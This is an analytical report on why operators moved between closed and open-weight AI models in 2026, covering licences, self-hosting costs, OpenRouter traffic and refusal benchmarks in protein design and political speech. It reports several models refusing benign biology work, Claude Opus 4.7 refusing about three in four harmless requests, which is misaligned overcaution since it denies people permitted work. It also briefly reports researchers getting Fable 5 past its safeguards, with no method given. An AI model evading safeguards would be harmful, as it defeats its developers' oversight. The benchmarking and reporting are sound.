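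An operator can face greater liability when it hosts its own model. Llama 4's licence provides the model "as is" and makes the operator responsible for deciding whether it suits the purpose. If somebody sues Meta over the operator's use of the model, the operator must cover Meta's losses. Kimi K3's licence also disclaims all warranties and liability. If the protein-design firm sold a faulty design made with either model, it would be unlikely to recover the cost from the model's developer.

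### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Muse Spark Open, for example, was already behind Meta's newest models when Meta published its weights. The analyst Nick Patience writes in *Patience on AI* (2026) that Meta has "one model to sell and one to give away". In early August 2026, Meta's newest model was Muse Spark 1.2, available over its API. Ten weeks later, Meta published the weights as Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the same model. By then Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 and the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

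The gap between models from different developers depends on the task. Hürriyet Daily News reported in July that GLM-5.2 performed nearly as well as the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on several benchmarks. The difference was much larger on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. The table's results for the two closed models come from noze, and those for GLM-5.3 come from SemiAnalysis. Z.ai adjusted the time budgets in its own tests for each model's speed.

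| Model | Weights | Tasks completed, two-hour budget | Tasks completed, six-hour budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Closed | 216 | 293 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Closed | 181 | 247 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Open | 105 | 130 |

Z.ai tested its own model, GLM-5.3, but took the other two results from elsewhere, so the comparison is rough. On these figures, GLM-5.3 completed about half as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3, which Z.ai also tested, completed only 36 tasks within the shorter budget. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so GLM-5.3 might compare less well with current closed models.

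When a closed model refuses an operator's requests, the operator has to compare the open model with whatever it would otherwise get. A security company with permission to attack a client's systems might find that Fable 5's filter blocks most of its work. For that company, an open model half as good would be an improvement if it answered the blocked requests. The benefit is less clear for the protein-design firm, because Fable 5 sends the firm's blocked requests to Opus 5. An open model would be useful only if it designed better binders than Opus 5. ExploitGym doesn't measure that, so the firm would have to run both models on its own designs.

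### What self-hosting costs

Large open-weight models need a lot of memory. ApX's *GLM-5.3* estimates that the model needs about 1,532 gigabytes at full precision, even with fairly short prompts, which requires 16 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. Compression reduces the memory needed by storing each parameter less precisely, at some risk to quality. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, other developers had published several compressed versions.

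Muse Spark Open can run on less expensive equipment. Meta says it fits on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, its 816 billion parameters would take up 1,632 gigabytes, more than the two machines hold, so the desktop version must store each parameter in roughly one byte or less.

Suppose the protein-design firm buys the two Macs. Willison (2026) put the price of the previous generation with the same memory at $10,000 each in January. If the new ones cost the same and last three years, the hardware will cost about $6,700 a year. Suppose also that an engineer who costs the firm $200,000 a year spends a fifth of their time keeping the system running. That adds $40,000, bringing the total to about $46,700 a year before electricity.

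Renting the model costs far less at small volumes. Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026) gives a standard price for the coding tool built on Muse Spark 1.2 of $1.25 per million tokens of input and $4.25 per million of output. Suppose the firm could rent the model at that price and that one design job reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000:

0.2 × $1.25 + 0.02 × $4.25 = $0.335

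At 10,000 jobs a year, the firm would pay $3,350. Self-hosting would cost about $43,000 more, which is the price of removing the provider's filters and account rules. Self-hosting would break even at about 139,000 jobs a year, or 380 a day. Most of its cost is the engineer's time. Even if the computers were free, the firm would need about 119,000 jobs a year to cover that time.

The two Macs would also be slow for that much work. The model uses 42 billion of its parameters to generate each token, or 42 gigabytes at one byte each. Each Mac can read 1.2 terabytes of memory a second. If both read at full speed constantly, they could produce at most about 57 tokens a second for a single job. At that rate, generating the output of 139,000 jobs would take about 560 days. The firm could speed this up by running several jobs at once or compressing the model further, but it would probably need more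 hardware at the break-even volume.

The cost comparison favours self-hosting more as an operator grows, because the engineer's time doesn't rise in proportion to the number of requests. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that open models become a "no-brainer" to consider once a business has enough traffic for the cost of each request to matter. Beltagy also named heavily regulated businesses such as banks and hospitals, for which keeping data on their own premises can justify a higher price.

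The engineer spends some time on work that a provider used to do. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, told Kulp that a business has to choose a model, decide how to host it and pick its first uses. Kulp adds that businesses need to evaluate the model rigorously and check where the files came from, since a download could carry malware. Tanium was still working out what governance it needed.

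The operator also becomes responsible for safety checks. Anthropic's filter blocks some of the protein-design firm's harmless requests, but it would also stop a customer who used the firm's software to look for a more dangerous toxin. On a self-hosted model, only the model's trained refusals and the firm's own checks could stop that customer. The firm would have to decide which requests to block, build or buy a filter, and review what the filter catches. If it blocked too many harmless requests, its customers would have the same problem that led the firm to leave Anthropic. Llama 4's use policy also requires operators to tell users about any known dangers of their system.

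### A copy that stays and a successor that may not come

Hürriyet Daily News notes that neither the developer of an open-weight model nor a government can take back copies that people have downloaded. An operator with its own copy can keep using it after the developer withdraws the model, changes its strategy or goes out of business.

An operator's legal right to run an open-weight model depends on the licence. GLM-5.2's MIT licence has no clause allowing Z.ai to end it. Llama 4's licence ends automatically if the operator sues anyone alleging that the model or its output infringes the operator's intellectual property, and Meta can also end it for a breach. Meta couldn't delete the model from the operator's machines, but it could sue a business that kept using the model after the licence ended.

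The operator has no comparable control over the next version. Many developers built projects on Meta's Llama models, but Meta launched their successor, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without releasing its weights. *Life After Llama* reports that the decision worried those developers. Meta returned to open releases in August with Muse Glimmer. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it wouldn't say whether the weights would follow, according to Constantin. In October it released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. An operator that plans its product around Meta's next open model can't be sure Meta will release one.

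A model's successor can also have a stricter licence. Moonshot asked large users of Kimi K2 only to display its name, but a year later it required many companies that rent out Kimi K3 to negotiate an agreement. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the plain MIT licence, then about ten weeks later released GLM-5.3 under a licence that included a security review, though it kept MIT for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Operators that already had the older models kept the original terms for those models.

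An operator that stays with an old copy falls further behind as newer models improve. SemiAnalysis lists Z.ai's own scores on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of difficult tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 scored 4.6 and GLM-5.3 scored 28.3. Z.ai started from the same base model both times, so the whole gain came from further training. An operator with GLM-5.2 also had that base model and the right to train it, but would have needed Z.ai's data, computing power and expertise to make the same progress. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, the operator could have stayed with the weaker model or used Z.ai's API, under whatever limits Z.ai set there.

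## Cases of switching, and what operators were leaving

Many operators changed models in 2026, and most of those who publicly explained why cited price. An operator can move all its traffic to another developer without ever having had a request refused, so the amount of switching is a poor measure of how many operators were trying to get around a provider's limits.

### Why operators leave

Operators leave a model for four main reasons. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the operator would accept a replacement with the same restrictions on content and use. The table applies this question to the protein-design firm.

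| Reason for leaving | How the firm might meet it | Would an equally restrictive model do? |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Each design costs too much | Yes, if it is cheaper |
| Reliability | The API is often slow or down | Yes, if it is steadier |
| Loss of access | The provider drops the firm or withdraws the model | Yes, if the firm can get it |
| Restrictions on content or use | The model declines to design the EGFR binder | No |

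Strictly speaking, only an operator in the last row is escaping a floor. Loss of access is a close case, because a provider's rules about who can be a customer are part of its floor. But if Anthropic barred the firm over its new majority owner, the firm would need a supplier that accepted it, and that supplier's filters could be just as strict.

An operator often has several reasons at once. Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear told Kulp that open-weight models could cut costs and respond faster, and would avoid the risk of an AI lab building a product that competes with SmartBear's. The last reason concerns the supplier's business plans, so even an equally restricted model would address it if its developer stayed out of SmartBear's market.

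### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The clearest loss of access came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter containing the order came from the Commerce Department.

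The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic cut them off too. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available, so operators that had built on Fable 5 could fall back to Opus 4.8 without changing providers.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic repeated the exercise and reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code.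 Anthropic had an interest in this result. If it is right, withdrawing Fable 5 kept little from attackers, who could have used Kimi K2.7, which nobody can withdraw once it has been downloaded.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platform the next day, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious use it found, and to help with standards for later models.

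Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Those requests go to Opus 4.8. An operator that waited out the 18 days therefore returned to a more restricted product than before.

Few operators could turn to OpenAI's newest model in the meantime. On 26 June, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company shared its partners' participation with the government, but chief executive Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance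 for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, also describes individual approval, for about 20 partners. By 8 July, after more testing, the government had cleared a wide release. OpenAI's other customers kept the models they already had, so the restriction only delayed their access to the new one.

A week into the shutdown, the newsletter The AI Daily Brief described developers trying combinations of models, including one of Moonshot's Kimi models, to approximate Fable 5's performance at a workable price. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, told Hürriyet Daily News that the episode was "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, argued that tying a product to one frontier model makes it much less reliable, and that large companies no longer buy from only one AI supplier. They worried about losing a capable model without warning.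 An equally good replacement with all of Fable 5's restrictions would have satisfied them if it had stayed available.

### The OpenRouter study

OpenRouter's traffic gives a broader picture than interviews with individual operators. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens that passed through the router, most between November 2024 and November 2025. Its authors work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Their records included which model and provider handled each request, how many tokens it used and where the customer's account was billed, but not the text of any prompt or answer.

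To learn what people used the models for, the researchers relied on labels that OpenRouter had produced separately. OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts and responses through a Google service that sorts text by topic. The service read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. The researchers ignored labels with confidence scores below 0.5, then grouped the rest into categories such as programming, translation and roleplay. Consistent labels go back only to May 2025.

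The labelled sample may also be unrepresentative. It comes from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount, so it probably over-represents those who care most about price. Customers who use a model for tasks that other models refuse may be among the least willing to share their data.

Over the year, closed models from outside China averaged about 70% of weekly tokens, open-weight models from China 13.0%, and open-weight models from elsewhere 13.7%. The open-weight share grew to about a third by late 2025. It jumped when developers released strong models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and the gains lasted beyond the first weeks. The researchers infer that operators were using the new models in real products rather than just trying them out.

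### Market shares in 2026

Open and Chinese models gained much more ground in 2026. Hürriyet Daily News reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* uses CNBC figures for all traffic, while eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* covers only traffic from American companies. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) measures the open-weight share of the tokens that OpenRouter assigns to named models, so its figure is not strictly comparable with the OpenRouter study's.

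| Share of tokens on OpenRouter | Earlier | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic and OpenAI combined | 55% in January 2026 | 33% in June | Hürriyet Daily News |
| Chinese models, all customers | 11% on average in 2025 | Over 30% every week from 8 February, with a peak of 46% | The Decoder |
| Chinese models, US companies | Under 10% in mid-2025 | About 60% in mid-2026 | eWeek |
| Open-weight models | About a third in late 2025 | 69.1% in one week in mid-2026 | Aubakirova and colleagues; Tunguz |

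The government's crackdown can explain little of the fall from 55% to 33%, although Hürriyet Daily News reports the fall in an article about the crackdown. The order on Fable 5 came on 12 June, more than five months into the period, and Chinese models had by then been above 30% for four months.

Several US companies were also moving away from flat-rate subscriptions in June, according to Digital Today. Operators newly billed by usage had a reason to look for cheaper tokens whether or not they had ever used Fable 5. In the week ending 15 June, which included the order, OpenRouter's total traffic rose from 44.6 to 47.1 trillion tokens, and the three most-used models were all Chinese.

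A provider's share can fall even if no customers leave. CodeSOTA (2026), a site that tracks AI models, compared April 2026 with a year earlier. Traffic to Chinese developers' models grew from 1.02 trillion tokens, or 15% of the total, to 39.9 trillion, or 52%, so the total must have grown from about 6.8 trillion to about 77 trillion. Anthropic's share fell from about 25% to 12%, which means its traffic grew more than fivefold, from roughly 1.7 trillion tokens to 9.2 trillion. Much of the change in share could have come from new customers and new uses, with existing customers still sending Claude as much work as before.

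Measuring usage by tokens also gives cheap models more weight than measuring it by spending. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic accounts for about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of its customers' spending. On those figures, customers pay about seven times as much per token for Claude as they pay on average for the platform's other models. They presumably use Claude for work where they think it is worth the higher price.

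OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and its customers have chosen a service built for switching. Its figures don't include, for example, a bank that uses Claude under a direct contract with Anthropic. Tunguz notes that they exclude all traffic on the leading developers' own services, which makes closed models look less popular than they are. The figures also leave out self-hosted models, which account for much of the use of open models, especially the small ones that people most often run themselves. These two omissions bias the comparison between open and closed models in opposite directions, and OpenRouter's data can't show which is larger.

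Evidence from outside OpenRouter suggests a slower shift. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management company Ramp, told Kulp in August that business spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate. Spending rose when a new Chinese model attracted attention, but not enough to threaten the leading labs. Scott Likens of the consultancy PwC said clients often asked about open-weight models but weren't yet using them at scale. Because their tokens are cheap, open-weight models can have a large share of the tokens counted by OpenRouter and a small share of the spending tracked by Ramp.

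### Companies that left to save money

The assistant start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said the change saves millions, according to The Decoder. Justin Summerville of OpenRouter said Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than American ones. eWeek reports that DoorDash and Airbnb have also adopted Chinese models as cheaper alternatives to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026) describes companies trying Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models to save money as American prices rise.

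Other companies were still deciding in August. SmartBear had spent a year and a half exploring what AI could do for its products, with little concern for cost, and was now testing whether it could deliver the same value for less. If the tests went well, Nowlan planned to route some prompts to an open-weight model. Smartsheet, which makes work-management software, mostly used Anthropic's and Amazon's models. Its chief executive, Rajeev Singh, saw open models mainly as protection against unpredictable prices.

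An operator that switches for price still exchanges one set of limits for another. Lindy no longer has to work within Anthropic's filters, but DeepSeek's models have restrictions too, and because Lindy moved for price, we can't infer from the move whether it finds them looser. Nowlan accepted that Chinese models may carry political biases but thought these would hardly affect technical work such as choosing which software tool to call. Tanium, the security company that was still working out its governance, was less sure. Its technology chief, Harman Kaur, told Kulp that Chinese open models "tend to perform better" but didn't know whether Tanium should offer them to customers.

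### Companies that left over restrictions

Two well-known cases date from 2021, when OpenAI tightened control over products built on its GPT-3 model. One was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game from the start-up Latitude. OpenAI found that some players were producing sexual stories about children and demanded action. Latitude added a filter, which also caught innocent stories, and players protested. By the end of the year, Latitude had moved much of the game to models from the Israeli company AI21 Labs and to open models. These models were also cheaper, so even here it is unclear how much the restrictions contributed to the switch.

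Project December is better evidence. The programmer Jason Rohrer built the site on GPT-3 to let people create their own chatbots, and one user made a chatbot that imitated his dead fiancée. OpenAI asked Rohrer to add filters and monitor conversations. He refused, lost access to GPT-3 and continued with weaker open models. Rohrer accepted lower quality to avoid the rules, so an equally restrictive replacement would have been useless to him.

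Companion and fiction apps may still be leaving closed models for similar reasons. In the OpenRouter study, closed models' share of roleplay tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by the autumn, while the share handled by open models from outside China rose from 22% to 43%. Roleplay made up about 52% of all tokens that open-weight models handled, and programming made up 15% to 20%. For Chinese open models, roleplay made up about 33%, and programming and technology 39%.

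Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract roleplay partly because content filters constrain them less. That is plausible, but they didn't have the text of the conversations, so they couldn't count refusals. Price could produce the same pattern. People who chat with a fictional character for hours use many tokens, often with no business paying for them, and may not need the best model. Developers had also begun to train models specifically for dialogue.

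The roleplay category covers fan fiction and interactive games as well as erotic conversation, which is more likely to trigger a filter. In the PDF of the study by Aubakirova and colleagues, roleplay includes everything that Google's service labels "Adult", while the web version lists adult content as a separate category. The share of roleplay most likely to be refused is therefore uncertain.

Security and biology teams had good reason to leave in 2026, but there is little public evidence that they changed supplier because of safety filters. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and it had deliberately set a wider safety margin than for any earlier model. OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6's safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly where attack and defence look alike. Instead of leaving Anthropic, some teams could apply for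 an exemption, and others could send only the blocked requests elsewhere and keep Claude for everything else.

The US defence department, a much larger customer, fell out with Anthropic because the company would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Zafar (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. According to a Fortune headline that ran beside Sataua's article, the department is opening ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million service members and civilian staff. The dispute shows that limits on use can end a provider's relationship with a very large customer. It is weaker evidence that the department chose ChatGPT and Grok for their looser terms, since an organisation of that size might have wanted several suppliers anyway.

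### Why restrictions barely register in the totals

Most operators rarely meet a refusal. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government* gives Anthropic's estimate, made before it added the stricter coding filter, that safeguards sent fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions to Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the same switch in 8% of its benchmark tasks, mostly on scientific questions. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit on work towards frontier models affected fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

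Suppose a job costs $1 on a closed model, and the operator pays even when the model declines. If the model declines a share r of jobs, each finished job costs 1/(1 − r) dollars, or about $1.05 when it declines 5%. An open model that is 60% cheaper and declines nothing would cost $0.40. The lower price accounts for at least $0.60 of the $0.65 saved, and avoiding refusals accounts for about $0.05. If the closed model declined 90% of jobs, as it might for a biology company, each finished job would cost $10, and refusals would matter far more than price. A few operators could therefore have left solely because of restrictions without visibly changing OpenRouter's totals.

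A change in a filter would give researchers a better test, as long as the price stayed the same. SecureBio recorded one candidate around the start of November, when Claude Opus 5.5 began to answer many more harmless and borderline biology questions. If operators had been avoiding Claude because of its biology filter, its share of biology requests should have risen afterwards by more than its share of, say, programming requests. If the biology share rose by six percentage points and the programming share by one, the filter change would be a reasonable explanation for the five-point difference. Researchers could make this comparison using OpenRouter's topic labels, but only for customers who agree to share their data.

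## How much refusals differ from one provider to another

OpenRouter's traffic shows which models operators choose, but not which requests those models would refuse. Researchers can measure refusals by sending the same prompts to many models. In one test on protein design, refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The rates differ much less on routine medical questions, which leading models almost never refuse, and on plainly harmful requests, most of which they refuse.

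### The same task with a more dangerous target

Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench from 47 protein-design tasks and wrote three versions of each, with different targets. The benign version names a human protein with no biosecurity flag, such as EGFR. The borderline version names a protein from an organism that laboratories handle under strict containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use version, which could serve either medicine or a weapon, names a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. If a model refuses the dual-use version but not the benign one, the target is the likely reason.

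The researchers ran each of the 141 prompts five times on every model in May 2026. Three judge models labelled most of the answers, and no judge labelled answers from its own company's models. An answer counted as a refusal if the model declined outright or did a different task instead. Across all the models, 30.2% of answers were refusals, 52.8% completed the whole task and 15.8% completed part of it.

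Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with an openly harmful aim and no stated medical or defensive reason. They expect a well-aligned model to refuse these at least 95% of the time. They have not published the wording of the prompts. The table gives refusal rates for 11 of the 19 models.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All 141 prompts | 15 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
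| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 73.3% |
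| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

If the protein-design firm works mostly on human proteins, the benign column matters most. On these figures, Claude Opus 4.7 would refuse about three in four of the firm's requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro about one in 26. Kimi K2.6 refused the most, although Moonshot publishes its weights. A firm that chose Kimi to avoid Anthropic's limits could have faced even more refusals.

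Weidener and colleagues also measure how well each model tells dangerous work from harmless work, using Youden's J, which here is the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign one. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones would score 1, and a model that refused both at the same rate would score 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more prompts overall. Kimi K2.6 scored only 0.038 because it refused nearly everything. The measure treats every dual-use refusal as correct, but the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so a company developing an antitoxin would dispute that.

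Claude's score fell from 0.667 with Opus 4.6 to 0.234 with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 refused every prompt that Opus 4.6 had refused, plus 23 that it had answered. Of those 23, 21 were benign, including eight binder designs. None of the 23 was dual-use, because Opus 4.6 had already refused every dual-use prompt. An operator that upgraded to Opus 4.7 would have had more harmless requests refused, even though it stayed with Anthropic.

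### Country, company and access path

The developer's country did not predict how often a model refused benign prompts. US models averaged 22.2% and Asian models 16.8%, but a few models with high refusal rates account for most of both averages. Apart from Kimi K2.6, no Asian model refused more than 6.0%. The test included so few models, only one of them from Europe, that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

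After adjusting for the type of task and the level of risk, Weidener and colleagues found that prompts sent through Anthropic's API had about 21 times the odds of being refused. The odds are the share of prompts refused divided by the share not refused. Claude models refused 43.8% of benign prompts (odds of 0.78) and the other models refused 12.9% (odds of 0.15), an odds ratio of about 5. On borderline prompts, the rates were 93.1% and 16.5%, an odds ratio of about 68. The figure of 21 combines these very different cases, so it is a poor guide to any particular request.

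It is also based on only four Claude models, three of which gave almost identical results. When the researchers allowed for similarity among answers from the same model, the plausible range for the ratio widened to between 5.7 and 77.6, which is a large effect even at the low end.

The researchers attribute the effect to Anthropic's access path, which includes any filters as well as the model. They sent the Claude prompts to Anthropic's own API and counted both filter blocks and refusals written by the model. On the 15 harmful prompts, every Claude refusal was a filter block. Changing the system prompt did not affect how the two Claude models treated borderline and dual-use prompts, which also suggests a filter. By contrast, Amazon's Nova Pro refused no requests under three of the system prompts and 86.7% of requests under the fourth, which told it to decline anything that could help someone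 obtain a harmful biological agent.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of benign prompts when one of those system prompts described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work, compared with 41.7% when it had no system prompt. The protein-design firm might well describe its own customers in a similar way, which could increase refusals.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) counts filter blocks separately from written refusals on newer models. In August 2026, Jordan sent six models 7,664 prompts from ten public collections, ranging from harmless to harmful, and identified the blocks from codes returned by the APIs. Anthropic's filter blocked 794 of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 790 in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 blocks and 1,029 written refusals. Opus 5 was more permissive if only written refusals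 are counted, but blocks and written refusals together made up 20.7% of its responses, compared with 15.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An operator that rents Claude gets the filter with the model, so the relevant figure is the total of filter blocks and model refusals. Self-hosting an open-weight model removes only the filter blocks, so an operator considering it needs separate figures for the two. Weidener and colleagues accessed Kimi K2.6 through an API, so their results can't show how many of its refusals would remain after self-hosting.

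### Refusals by type of task

An average refusal rate can mislead a firm that mostly does one type of task. On benign prompts, the four Claude models together refused 10.1% of structure predictions, 33.9% of binder designs, 48.3% of sequence designs and 83.6% of enzyme designs. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the task types in advance by how directly someone could act on the result, and Claude's refusal rate rose roughly in that order.

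These rates compound when a job has several steps. Suppose a job predicts a structure, designs a binder and then designs a sequence, and stops at the first refusal. If a refusal at one step had no bearing on the others, the share of jobs that finished would be:

0.899 × 0.661 × 0.517 ≈ 0.31

Claude probably refuses several steps of the same project, so more of the other projects meet no refusals. At most 51.7% of projects would finish, if every project refused at an earlier step would also have failed at sequence design. At least 7.7% would finish, even if no project would have met more than one refusal.

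Models also differ in which tasks they refuse. Across all three risk levels, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of requests for bioinformatics scripts, the small programs that process biological data, and 57% of structure predictions. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused only 47% to 48% of the script requests. DeepSeek R1 also refused scripts more often than any other task, although it refused only 0.3% of prompts overall. A firm with access to both GPT-5.5 and one of these Claude models could send its script requests to Claude, so it would gain more from having both than their average refusal rates suggest.

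### Calculating the shared floor

The published tables give each model's refusal rate but not how often two models refuse the same prompt. The rates do limit this overlap. If one model refuses a fraction *a* of the prompts and another refuses a fraction *b*, the fraction both refuse is at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, which it reaches when one model refuses everything the other does.

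Claude Opus 4.7 refuses 76.6% of benign prompts and GPT-5.5 refuses 57.9%. A firm with access to both models would still get no answer to at least 34.5% of these prompts, because the two refusal rates add up to 134.5%. The share of prompts that both refuse would be about 44% (0.766 × 0.579) if their refusals were unrelated, and it can't exceed 57.9%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro refuses 3.8% of these prompts, so the share that all three models refuse can be at most 3.8%. The lower limit is a + b + c − 2, or zero if that is negative, where a, b and c are the models' refusal rates written as fractions. The same calculation gives the limits for the other prompts.

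| Prompts | Refused by both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Refused by Gemini 3.1 Pro as well |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 34.5% to 57.9% | 0% to 3.8% |
| Borderline | 48.1% to 51.9% | 0% to 2.6% |
| Dual-use | 87.7% | 4.7% to 17.0% |
| 15 harmful prompts | 100% | 96.0% |

With these three models, the protein-design firm would get an answer to nearly all its harmless requests, and a customer who openly wanted to cause harm would almost always fail. Grok 4.20 also refuses all 15 harmful prompts, so adding it leaves that customer's failure rate at 96%. Adding Mistral Large 3 cuts the rate to 1.3% at most. Mistral could also lower the maximum share of benign prompts that go unanswered, but only from 3.8% to 0.4%. The firm would get answers to a few more harmless requests but lose almost all the protection that the other models' refusals had given it.

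The shared floor depends on whether each model can do the work, but these limits don't include that, so the 3.8% cap holds only if Gemini could do all the benign tasks well. Suppose Gemini could do 70% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could each do them all. Gemini would be no help with the other 30%, so the cap would rise to 33.8%. The floor would be about 14.5% if the refusals and Gemini's abilities were all unrelated.

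Some models with low refusal rates also give incomplete answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17.0% of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, but it fully answered only 16.2% and left out substantial parts of the task for 64.3%. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of the 18 models they class as frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial help with at least 10% of them. Llama 3.3 70B, which they don't class as a frontier model, refused the least of all. RefusalBench records whether an answer addresses the task, not whether the resulting protein would work, so an operator that adds Llama 3.3 70B to a router may get past a refusal but receive a design that fails in the laboratory.

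The researchers have published their labels for each prompt and model, so the firm could count how often two models refused the same prompt instead of relying on bounds for that overlap. A test of which answers were good enough to use is still missing.

### Contentious political speech

Companies' models also differ widely in how they respond to requests for controversial writing. SpeechMap, an open research project, asks models to write contentious speech and has collected about 569,000 responses from 269 models. A judge model labels most responses as complete, evasive or a denial, and each model's score is the percentage of its responses labelled complete. Overall, 63.6% of responses were complete, 28.3% were denials and 7.4% were evasive.

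SpeechMap also gives each lab a score, a six-month moving average of its models' results that weights the newest releases most heavily. Anthropic's was 39.3, and individual Claude models ranged from 20.8 for Haiku 4.5 to 50.7 for Opus 4.5. xAI's models typically score above 90, and Mistral Large 3 scored 98.1. An earlier SpeechMap ranking of 19 labs put two large US developers near the bottom, with OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th.

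A campaign group that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 29.0, would not get a complete answer to 71% of these requests. If it also used Mistral Large 3, at most 1.9% would go without a complete answer. Capability is less of an obstacle here than in protein design, since most current models can write a persuasive essay.

A setting within one model can matter as much as the choice of provider. Grok 4.20 gave complete answers 98.2% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 62.6% when it didn't, so an operator that turned reasoning off to save money would have received far more incomplete answers. SpeechMap suggests that xAI may have tuned the model's behaviour only in reasoning mode. Results can also change after release, as they did when xAI changed one model's system prompt after a poor SpeechMap score.

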